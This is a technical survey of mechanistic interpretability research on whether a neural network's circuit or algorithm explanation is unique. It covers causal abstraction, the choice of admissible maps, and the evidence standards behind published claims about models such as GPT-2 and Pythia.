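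Two placements of an algorithm can differ without conflicting. Suppose the first hidden layer computes OR and AND, and the second layer copies both values before the output neuron combines them. Placing the algorithm in either layer is correct, though each placement omits a step that a fuller description would include. Whether two placements are incompatible therefore depends on how their locations are connected.

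Nobody has sorted the hundreds of thousands of explanations of the wider networks in this way. The small lists suggest that most would fail stricter tests, but they do not show that only one would pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. The paper studies how to determine whether two different networks share an interpretation.

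### Objections and replies

Méloux and colleagues reject the objection that these networks are too small to tell us about useful ones. They argue that the problem persists as networks grow, and the counts rise with width. They also found 3,209 valid subnetworks in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Many parts of that network can therefore do the task, but they may all use the same algorithm.

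A more serious objection is that the criteria are weak. XOR has only four inputs, and there are sixteen functions of two bits, so part of a network could compute XOR by chance. The criteria also do not penalise an explanation for the components it ignores. A subnetwork can get all four answers right on its own even if the full network computes them in another way, and a mapping can have an IIA of 1 without describing what the unassigned neurons do.

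Méloux and colleagues accept that stricter criteria may help, and suggest basing them on causal abstraction or requiring an explanation to pass several tests. They say uniqueness may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control a network, much as pragmatists about explanation would. If the goal is understanding, they think the lack of uniqueness is a problem. They also leave open the possibility that interpretability resembles sciences in which several valid theories coexist.

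### Simplicity and wider tests as tie-breakers

*how far can observation take us*, a blog post on a similar XOR network, shows that taking the smallest subnetwork can fail as a way to choose between perfect ones. It reports many subnetworks with perfect accuracy. In many pairs of these, neither contains the other, and some have the same number of connections arranged differently.

The post then tests the candidates on more inputs, first with noise added to the bits and then with values far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. Wider tests like these can reject a candidate, but in a network trained without noise they rank the candidates inconsistently, since one subnetwork performs better on the noisy inputs and another on the distant ones. A later post in the series, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that counterfactual tests rule out more candidates but do not settle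 which connections belong in the explanation.

Training a network to be sparse, rather than choosing a sparse explanation afterwards, may do little to make its explanation unique. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop study of small networks trained on logic tasks, found only a weak correlation between sparsity and uniqueness. Wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had also found. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits increased. Counting circuits can therefore suggest less uniqueness even as the network's causal structure becomes simpler.

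### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every subnetwork of a language model, but they can run a search repeatedly and compare the results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-2 on indirect object identification, where the model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". Their search chooses which connections to keep, sets all others to zero, and penalises connections that earlier circuits used.

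Two of the perfectly accurate circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and shared only 96. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty circuits found in this way had just 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues also prove that such circuits should exist under mild assumptions. If each connection adds a contribution to the model's output, there are so many possible subsets that some very different ones have nearly the same sum. These subsets also give the same answer if the correct answer leads by enough.

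The theorem shows that different subsets can give the same answer, but not that the full model gets its answer in different ways. A search that selects a thousand connections for accuracy may put together a computation that the full model doesn't use. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two runs was 6% when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words. The stricter requirement therefore excluded many alternatives, but the runs still did not converge on one circuit.

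Makou, Niu and colleagues give reasons to think that many such circuits are versions of one mechanism in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of words, and varied how common the words were. Two circuits from the same model and the same range of word frequency overlapped by only 38% to 79% on average. But connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range raised accuracy on other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

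Makou and colleagues also ran their tests on small transformers that they had trained to follow two rules, using different components for each. The tests detected the difference, so they can find separate mechanisms when these exist.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 on indirect object identification. He searched for circuits using 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of them produced one. These circuits are not interchangeable, because the median pair shared 4% of their connections and the circuits failed on different examples. Any two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is almost exactly what their accuracy alone would produce (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015).

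Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale also changed the method and the definition of success. In his study too, resampling the prompts barely changed what a circuit implied about the model. The average accuracy of his circuits ranged from 51% for small ones to 95% for large ones, so they are more like Dennett's two patterns with different errors than like exact abstractions. The statements Mahale derived from them were unstable, with 41% of circuits pointing mainly to large circuits in early layers and 28% to small ones in late layers. These statements conflict only if each means that the behaviour depends on those layers alone.

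In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave two-step questions to three language models with one to two billion parameters each. One example is who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar. For each question, he selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This often changed the model's answer to that of the simpler question, which is Simba in this example. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons.

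The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model narrowly preferred the right answer and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these two sets of cases after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is exploratory.

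Addition would produce this pattern. Suppose each of twelve neurons adds 1 to a score and the answer changes when the total reaches 4. Any four neurons are then enough, which gives 495 different minimal subsets, many of them with no neuron in common. If the answer changes only at 7, any two sufficient subsets must overlap, because there are only twelve neurons. In both cases, every subset fits the same description, in which twelve neurons each add 1 to a score. The effects Yavuz measured were close to additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects typically explained 84% to 90% of the variation. His separate subsets are therefore weak evidence that these models use several different algorithms.

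## Which mappings between network and algorithm should count

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of a formula to particular neurons. In larger networks, researchers usually recode the activations first. How much recoding they allow affects which algorithms a network can be said to implement and how those algorithms compare with one another.

### Two circuits, three orderings

The circuit that compares B1 with B2 and the variant that Geiger and colleagues use as a test case show both effects. Their paper calls the original M and the variant M*. In M*, D1 makes the same comparison as B1, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2.

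The circuits react differently to interventions. Both output 1 for the input 1100. Setting B1 to 0 in M changes the output to 0, but setting D1 to 0 in M* leaves the output at 1 because it depends only on D2.

Recoding removes this difference. Since B2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2, we can convert any pair of D values into B values and back. To set B1 to 0 in M* on the input 1100, we convert D1 = 1 and D2 = 1 into B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, change B1 to 0, and convert back. This gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, so the output changes to 0, as M predicts. The intervention works only because the conversion also changes D2.

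Geiger and colleagues call an invertible recoding a translation. They say a network implements an algorithm, relative to a class of admissible translations, if some translation in the class turns the network into a model that the algorithm abstracts. If every translation is admissible, M* implements M. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under intervention does not establish where the low-level model represents each variable. In M*, nothing corresponds to B2 until someone combines D1 and D2.

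Linear maps, which can only add and rescale activations, give a third result. Suppose we build each circuit as a small network with one neuron per intermediate variable. M's network outputs 1 if B1 + B2 is 0 or 2, and M*'s network outputs 1 if D2 is above one half. If we allow only single neurons, neither circuit is an abstraction of the other, because neither B neuron alone determines D2 and neither D neuron alone determines B2.

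With linear maps, M* becomes an abstraction of M's network. We recode the two neurons as p = B1 + B2 and q = B1. We let q stand for D1 and p for D2, which is 1 if p is 0 or 2, and 0 if p is 1. Swapping in the source's value of p gives the source's answer. Swapping q alone leaves the sum, and therefore the output, unchanged, as M* predicts.

The reverse fails. After a swap in any linear recoding of M*'s network, D2 is the sum of one number from the source and one from the base. If the base has B2 = 1, D2 must exceed the threshold when the source has B1 = 1 but not when it has B1 = 0, so sources with B1 = 1 must contribute the larger number. If the base has B2 = 0, the requirement is reversed, so they must contribute the smaller number. Both can't be true, because a source contributes the same number whatever the base.

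The two circuits are therefore incomparable if we allow only single neurons, M* is the coarser one if we allow linear maps, and they are the same description if we allow every invertible map.

### Any algorithm fits if any map is allowed

The main theorem of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concerns the most permissive case, in which a researcher may recode each layer with any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem covers all swaps of values that come from actual inputs, including swaps on top of earlier swaps. It assumes that:

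- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, which is true of texts and digital images but not of arbitrary real numbers
- different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, some setting of the activations makes the network clearly prefer each possible answer
- the network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and a spare neuron in every layer
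- the network solves the task.

The second assumption excludes the XOR network whose hidden layer merges 01 and 10. But the paper proves that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies this assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding error.

A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network for XOR has two hidden neurons, and its four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce four different pairs of activations. We number the inputs 0 to 3 and recode the layer so that input k has the coordinates (k, k). The first coordinate will stand for a variable of the algorithm, and the second is spare. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can use a table to read any variable off the first one.

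A swap replaces only the first coordinate. With base 00 and source 01 it produces (1, 0), which no input produces, so we can choose which activations (1, 0) stands for. We choose activations that make the network output whatever the algorithm predicts after this swap, which is 1 if the variable is OR and 0 if it is "first only". Once we have chosen activations for all twelve such mixed pairs, the algorithm passes every swap. The map stays invertible because infinitely many activations produce each output, so every mixed pair can have its own.

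The network's computation determines only the four ordinary answers, and whoever fills in the table supplies the other twelve. Chalmers's requirement of separate components does not rule out this version of Putnam's conclusion, because the recoding creates those components.

### Learning the maps

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it. Researchers usually look for one with distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher keeps the network fixed, chooses a layer, starts from an arbitrary rotation of its activations, and decides how many rotated coordinates will represent each variable. The search then performs many swaps in these coordinates, compares each output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps not used in the search.

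*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* replaces the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated maps. The first tests used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three layers of sixteen neurons. IIA for the both-equalities and left-only algorithms fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with reversible networks. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

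The experiments on language models gave a more extreme result. They tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The algorithm chooses between two names using one variable, which records the order in which they recur. The reversible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, although these never learn the task. The theorem does not apply to models that fail the task, so the problem extends further in practice than the proof covers.

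The maps failed for one algorithm, "identity of first argument", which stores the first of the four objects and computes everything else from it and the other three. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. A follow-up experiment found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, so the activations still held the information. The reversible map got over 99% of its training swaps right when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The map was probably too small to fit the function that the proof requires.

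Distances between activations suggest why that function is so complicated. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs that differ in one of the two comparisons are about 45 times as far apart as the closest pairs that agree on both. For the raw inputs, the ratio is about two. The network has nearly erased the information about which object came first, so a map that recovers it has to magnify tiny differences. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived the maps are. That fits this algorithm, but reversible networks learned maps for the other two without much trouble.

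### What is left of the ordering

If every map is allowed, every algorithm for a network's task that is small enough to fit in the network is a true description of it. For XOR, these include both the OR/AND and the first-only/second-only algorithms, which are still incomparable. The single-hierarchy assumption therefore fails, but the failure comes from allowing every map, not from the network itself.

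Allowing each placement its own recoding also removes most conflicts. Two placements of OR in an XOR network conflicted because they implied contrary things about the same neurons. With separate recodings, they concern different coordinates, so both can pass.

Convergence also becomes trivial, since all sufficiently large networks that solve a task have the same true descriptions. We would still have a partial order of the algorithms for the task, but we could write it down without examining any network.

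### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. A network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. The rest of the network may not be able to use a quantity that only a complicated function can extract.

The early results were encouraging. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not match the both-equalities algorithm to groups of neurons in their trained network, but the match was exact after a rotation. The first-argument algorithm did not fit, so the method ruled out a formula that gives the right answer on every input.

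Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied the same approach to a language model in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They asked the seven-billion-parameter model Alpaca whether a price lay between two limits, and tested four candidate algorithms. The first checks whether the price is above the lower limit and leaves the rest to a later step. The second checks the price against each limit separately. The third measures how far the price is from the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range itself as a single variable. The two algorithms that check limits aligned well with the model, and the other two failed.

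The two surviving algorithms are nested, because dropping the upper check from the two-check algorithm gives the one that checks only the lower limit. Nobody included the algorithm that checks only the upper limit. If the two-check algorithm is true of Alpaca, so are both one-check algorithms, and neither of those nests in the other.

A better test of linear maps uses networks whose algorithm is already known. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes one with three comparisons, p, q and r. The task is to output "true" if p and q both hold or q and r both hold, which is the same as requiring q together with at least one of p and r. This gives two algorithms:

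- The first computes "p and q" and "q and r", and checks whether either is true.
- The second computes q and "p or r", and checks whether both are true.

The two algorithms do not nest, because each records something the other doesn't. The first distinguishes p alone from r alone when q is true, and the second records whether at least one of p and r holds even when q is false.

The experimenters trained one network to carry the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to carry the second algorithm's variables there. With linear maps from that layer, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With reversible networks as maps, the other algorithm scored almost as well as the true one in the first network and equally well in the second. Only the linear maps could therefore be used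 to identify which of the two non-nested algorithms each network had been trained to carry.

Linear maps can also be too strict. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's position in the size of its contribution to the hidden state, so no linear map separates the positions. They know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that linear maps cannot isolate, though many variables there need several dimensions. If one exists, a search limited to linear maps would miss a true algorithm that uses it.

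### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Linear maps can be too permissive as well, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They consider an algorithm that no competent model of English uses, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

Suppose a layer contains a neuron x that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but has no effect on anything later. Another neuron, y, is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and it controls the verb. We recode them as p = x and q = y − x. For "the man", x and y are both −1, so p is −1 and q is 0. If we swap in p = 1 from "the woman" and convert back, x and y = q + p both become 1, and the model now gives a plural verb the higher probability. As in M*, the swap works because the recoding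 makes it also change a second variable, the one that controls the output.

Sutter and colleagues describe a "parasite feature", which needs one direction that separates two classes of input and another that steers the output. They prove that if the two classes form tight enough clusters, some invertible linear map aligns the network with an algorithm in which the class determines the output, even if the network never connects the class to the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

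They then found such maps in real models. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made gender control the number of the verb. In Llama3.1-8B, they looked for a variable that records whether adding the last digits of two numbers produces a carry, which is a reasonable hypothesis because people are taught to add that way. The model answers 27 + 64 with 91, and swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. They could not find the variable using rotations, but they did using the slightly more flexible maps.

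The variable was probably spurious. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that contained it, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The same kind of map could just as readily make the supposed carry add or subtract numbers other than 10, so finding a map that gives the correct carry is little evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

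Sutter and colleagues offer another check, which tests whether ordinary inputs use the connection that the swap exploits. A high IIA does not establish this. In the carry case, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

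*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards against contrived maps:

- assign separate parts of the system to separate variables
- penalise maps that ignore real causal influences
- intervene on several variables at once.

According to the paper, these should reduce the problem without eliminating it. The last would expose an equality network whose left-only and right-only algorithms each pass when tested alone but fail when tested together.

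### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm, since even a contrived map gives full control of one fixed network on a fixed set of inputs. But they expect a good explanation to predict new cases as well.

A contrived map is unlikely to help with that. In the XOR example, the table had an entry for each mixed pair, and a new input would need new entries that the old ones don't determine. If a map uses variables the network relies on, a new input should already produce the right values.

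The language-model experiments support this. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the reversible map no longer aligned the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible map still achieved perfect IIA, and a linear map also did reasonably well. The earlier success on untrained models apparently depended on memorising names. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a similar safeguard, a private test set for this task with names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

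Linear maps can also fail on new inputs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for a carry variable in four-digit addition, using rotations and 1,024 training pairs. On 64 new pairs, the best maps for two versions of a model succeeded 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. Such a result rules out every algorithm with that variable, at least in the places the researchers looked.

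Geiger and colleagues cite positive evidence from Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps. Variables located in a model on one version of a task help predict whether the model will succeed on another version. For example, versions of the price task might give amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tends to answer correctly when it applies the algorithm it already uses to the new input. This supports the claim that some alignments reveal more than how to control the outputs already tested.

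Testing predictions does not rule out every spurious alignment, though. The gender algorithm fails at once because it makes false predictions about ordinary sentences, such as "the woman are". But the carry algorithm, like any correct method of addition, gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, and Sutter and colleagues' map worked on sums it had not been trained on. The only evidence against this alignment came from testing whether the model depends on the supposed variable.

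### When the tests leave out the deciding inputs

An algorithm can pass every test and still misdescribe the network if the test inputs are too similar. Suppose a network copies its first input bit to a hidden neuron and from there to the output, and ignores the second bit. If we test it only on 00 and 11 and let the hidden neuron stand for the second bit, an algorithm that copies the *second* bit passes every test, including all four swaps. But on 10 that algorithm predicts 0, while the network outputs 1.

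One could defend the algorithm by restricting it to cases where the two bits are equal. Its predictions are then correct, but it still specifies the wrong cause. We can only discover this by changing one bit without the other, which the restriction rules out.

More varied tests would catch this mistake, but no finite set of tests would catch every mistake of this kind. Someone could always build a network that matches the algorithm on every tested input but differs from it on another. Success on new cases can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence, and it is stronger when the new cases separate causes that always occurred together in the old ones.

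*Bucketing the Good Apples* uses such limits to improve an algorithm. The researchers trained GPT-2 to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are each comparisons of two symbols. In one part of the network, a variable for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The researchers grouped together inputs that could exchange activations without errors. In one group, "a and b" was always false, so the final answer was c, and a feature that tracked only c could be mistaken for the answer. In the other group, "a and b" was always true. This showed them that the missing variable was "a and b", and when they added it to the algorithm, they found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. Repeating the procedure led them to the variable a.

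The same truth table also fits "(a or c) and (b or c)", which has different intermediate steps. The search for inputs on which an algorithm fails therefore both limited the algorithm's scope and gave evidence for one formula over the other.

### Why no restriction produces a single order

All these restrictions exclude some algorithms, and the stricter restrictions can exclude algorithms that should count. But none of them reliably leaves only algorithms that nest in a single order.

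| Algorithms | Single neurons | Linear maps | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and M*, built as small networks | Incomparable | M* is coarser | Same description |
| Two formulas for p, q and r, in a network trained to use one | Only the trained one fits | Only the trained one fits | Both fit and are incomparable |
| Left-only and right-only, in a network with separate neurons for L and R | Both fit and are incomparable | Both fit and are incomparable | Both fit and are incomparable |

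The last row does not change because dropping a variable requires no recoding. The left-only and right-only algorithms can use the same map as the both-equalities algorithm, so any class of maps that admits the both-equalities algorithm also admits the other two. The same is true of any other algorithm with two variables, neither of which determines the other.

Testing on new inputs does not change this argument. If the both-equalities algorithm correctly predicts every swap for a new set of objects, the left-only and right-only algorithms do too, because their predictions are a subset of its predictions. Requiring that the network use each variable does not change the argument either, because an equality network with separate neurons for L and R needs both.

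Restricting the maps can still determine whether the incomparable algorithms are parts of one larger algorithm. The left-only and right-only algorithms are parts of the both-equalities algorithm, but the two formulas for p, q and r have no common refinement that simple. An algorithm that covers both formulas has to distinguish six of the eight combinations of p, q and r, although each formula needs only four groups. In the network trained on the first formula, linear maps exclude the second formula, so the larger algorithm is unnecessary. Unrestricted maps would allow both formulas, along with every other way of computing the answer.

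## What a claim about a network's algorithm can say

Because several algorithms can be true of one network, a researcher who finds that algorithm A passes every test still has to decide what to report. There are three main options:

- **Bare claim:** the network implements A.
- **Relative claim:** A is an abstraction of the network, relative to these maps, inputs, interventions and error tolerance.
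- **Comparative claim:** A passed, and its rivals B and C failed.

### What each claim needs

An unqualified claim that a network implements algorithm A can mean either that A is the network's only algorithm or that A is one of its algorithms. The first reading is false for almost any network that implements an interesting algorithm, because dropping one of the algorithm's variables usually gives another true description of the network.

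The weak reading is too easy to satisfy, because almost any algorithm for the task fits if every map is admissible. Sun and Toneva prove a similar result about levels of detail. If two networks share an algorithm whenever they match at *some* level of detail, then any two networks that give the same answers share one, because we can ignore everything except the inputs and outputs. A bare claim therefore has a definite meaning only once the researcher specifies the level of detail and the admissible maps, which makes it a relative claim.

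A researcher making a relative claim should fix the class of maps before searching, because anyone who keeps widening the class will eventually find a map that works. The swaps should use inputs that were not used in the search, and some should change several variables at once. The error tolerance should limit the worst errors as well as the average error. An algorithm can meet these standards even if a rival algorithm also meets them.

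A comparative claim also needs tests on which the candidates predict different outcomes, with the same maps allowed for all of them. Some rivals should still pass, because a coarser version of A passes whenever A does. Researchers tested four algorithms on Alpaca's price task, and of the two that passed, one was a coarser version of the other.

The claim covers only the candidate algorithms on the list. Sun and Toneva point out that researchers propose candidates ad hoc, and an experiment that distinguishes the candidates may not test an assumption they share. This is why the networks with a second, hidden encoder for the pointer digit were falsely certified.

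### A published claim about modular addition

Nanda and colleagues made a bare claim in the abstract of their paper on addition modulo 113, writing that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". Chughtai and colleagues later summarised the result as strong evidence for "a completely understandable algorithm", although nobody had yet explained how the hidden layer does its part of the multiplication.

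A relative version might read, "In one trained one-layer transformer, a weighted sum of cos w(a + b − c) over five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Activations along certain directions in the hidden layer follow cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). Removing the five frequencies reduces performance to chance."

The evidence shows that the formula fits well and that the network depends on these frequencies, but it does not yet show that the Clock is an abstraction of the network in the strict sense. The interventions remove frequencies, whereas to test abstraction, researchers would need to swap a frequency's activations between inputs and state how many swaps are allowed to fail.

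The comparative version is that the five-frequency formula passed and a table of memorised answers failed. The table failed because the network correctly adds pairs it never saw in training. The comparison omits the Pizza algorithm because Zhong and colleagues proposed it later. Adding it now would do little to narrow the choice of algorithm, because a Pizza with secondary frequencies can also produce logits close to those of the Clock formula.

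Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results support a better claim comparing the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published: the hidden neurons' inputs form a disc in both, rather than a circle or a torus. In networks with a torus, four dimensions each explain about 25% of the variance, but two were enough in these networks. Each frequency cluster was also most active when a and b were close together, even in the supposed Clock. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on how close a and b are as a mark of the Pizza.

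For one frequency cluster in each of two networks, the disc passed and the circle and torus failed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion about Clocks in general.

A researcher who can't decide between two accounts can still state what they have in common. The template that McCracken and colleagues propose describes what the Clock and the Pizza share, but it does not predict what happens when someone swaps a cluster.

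### When several true descriptions do no harm

Two exact abstractions of a network make the same prediction for any output they both predict within the tested range, because each prediction matches what the network does. Someone who only wants to know the network's answers on those inputs can use whichever is more convenient.

Two algorithms that agree on every tested input can still differ on other inputs. Suppose a network adds modulo 113, but we test it only on pairs whose sum is below 113. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 113 both match the network on every test, but for 60 + 60 the first gives 120 and the second gives 7.

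Further training can also make one description false while another stays true, even if the network's answers stay the same. Take the equality network in which one neuron carries L, another carries R, and the output depends on whether they agree. Suppose that after more training the output layer compares y with z directly and no longer uses the R neuron. The left-only algorithm is still exactly true, but the right-only algorithm is now false at the R neuron, because setting R no longer changes anything. A researcher who had planned to control the network through R could not detect this from its answers.

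Claims about edits need the most care. Suppose a network for XOR has a hidden layer that copies the two input bits and later layers that compute the answer. If we only replace the whole hidden layer, and treat each algorithm's two variables as a single state, the OR/AND and first-only/second-only algorithms are both exact abstractions of the network.

Suppose someone wants to set the OR/AND algorithm's state to "exactly one input is on". They could use the activations for either 01 or 10. In the other algorithm, these are different states, "second only" and "first only", so the instruction doesn't determine that algorithm's state. The XOR output is 1 either way. But if the network has another output that reports the first bit, that output will be 0 with the activations for 01 and 1 with those for 10. Someone who knew only the OR/AND description would have no reason to expect this difference.

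The problem is worse when an edit writes in the average of the activations for several inputs, which is a common method. Each neuron's average is ½ over the inputs 01 and 10, and also over 00 and 11. Someone using the OR/AND algorithm might write in these values to mean "exactly one input is on" and expect the answer 1, while someone using the first-only/second-only algorithm might write in the same values to mean "neither first only nor second only" and expect 0. Both algorithms passed every swap between real inputs, but those swaps never tested these activations, because no real input produces them.

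How much ambiguity is tolerable therefore depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest minimum requirements in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Knowing the activations up to an invertible linear recoding is enough to read a yes-or-no property from them. Steering a model, which means pushing its activations in some direction to change its behaviour, requires the right group of directions. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires each direction individually. These requirements are proposals, and the paper lists the weakest requirement that works in practice as an open question.

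### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

It can be useful to claim that whatever algorithm one network uses, another uses too. Sun and Toneva call this interpretive equivalence. They define an implementation of an algorithm as any network that the algorithm describes under the admissible maps, and they count two algorithms as equivalent if they have the same implementations. This lets them compare networks without writing down an algorithm for either.

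Their method, Congruity, makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should preserve the network's algorithm. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If each network always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network, the score is 0. If it does so only half the time, as expected if the two share an algorithm, the score is 1.

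Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score also reflects how similar different algorithms are.

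Sun and Toneva then compared language models on indirect object identification. The average similarity score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. If the result is right, an explanation of how Pythia-160M does this task would also apply to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than seventeen times as large. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

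The method can also compare two tasks. In GPT-2, predicting the next word or symbol and identifying parts of speech had a score of 0.48. The score was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which both depend largely on grammar. The score for articles and prepositions was no different from the overall average.

A high score is evidence that the networks converged, but it does not identify the algorithm they share or show that they share only one. It also does not help answer whether one network can implement several algorithms that do not nest.

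The level of detail also depends on which changes the researcher treats as unimportant. For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide this, and Mahale's searches on GPT-2 show how much such circuits vary with the settings. Sun and Toneva's theorems also suggest that if an algorithm is so coarse that very different networks implement it, similar activations are weak evidence that two networks have equivalent algorithms.

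### Disclosing assumptions and matching words to evidence

A researcher who names an algorithm relies on identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment's result supports the causal claim. For a high IIA, one assumption is that the score reflects a real match and not just the flexibility of the search. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often report a score as if it made this assumption unnecessary.

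In an audit of ten well-known interpretability papers, including two on causal abstraction, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions behind it, and three separated them partially. The two that drew the distinction clearly were both critiques of existing methods.

The sample was small and deliberately selected, and one person coded it. Two coders in a larger audit of 30 papers also found no section on assumptions, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They couldn't tell from these whether the main text had such a section, so their finding adds little. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

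The proposal does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if it is, what strategy supports it. They want the main text to list numbered assumptions with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, authors should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

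For Nanda and colleagues, one entry might have been that no other algorithm produces logits that fit the Clock formula so well. Readers would then have known to look for such an algorithm, and later work on the Pizza algorithm cast doubt on that claim.

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers match the strength of their wording to their evidence, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest is association, as when a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request. The next is intervention, as when changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The highest is counterfactual, such as the claim that the model would have refused a particular request if its activations had been different.

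Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. Typically, a researcher had intervened on some activations and then written about "the circuit". A language model scored the claims with human oversight. When seven models repeated the scoring with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The scheme treats "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper later mentions that other circuits may exist. Joshi and colleagues stress that the 53.5% figure measures how readers could misunderstand a claim, not how many findings are wrong.

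The rungs don't fit claims of uniqueness well. If a model's output involves no random sampling, anyone can answer the counterfactual question directly by rerunning the same request with one activation changed, but no such rerun shows that a circuit is the only one. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues describe the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a separate problem of ruling out alternatives. Their checklist for authors includes a line for the alternatives that remain, which is probably its most useful line for non-unique explanations.

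### Whether qualified claims are still useful

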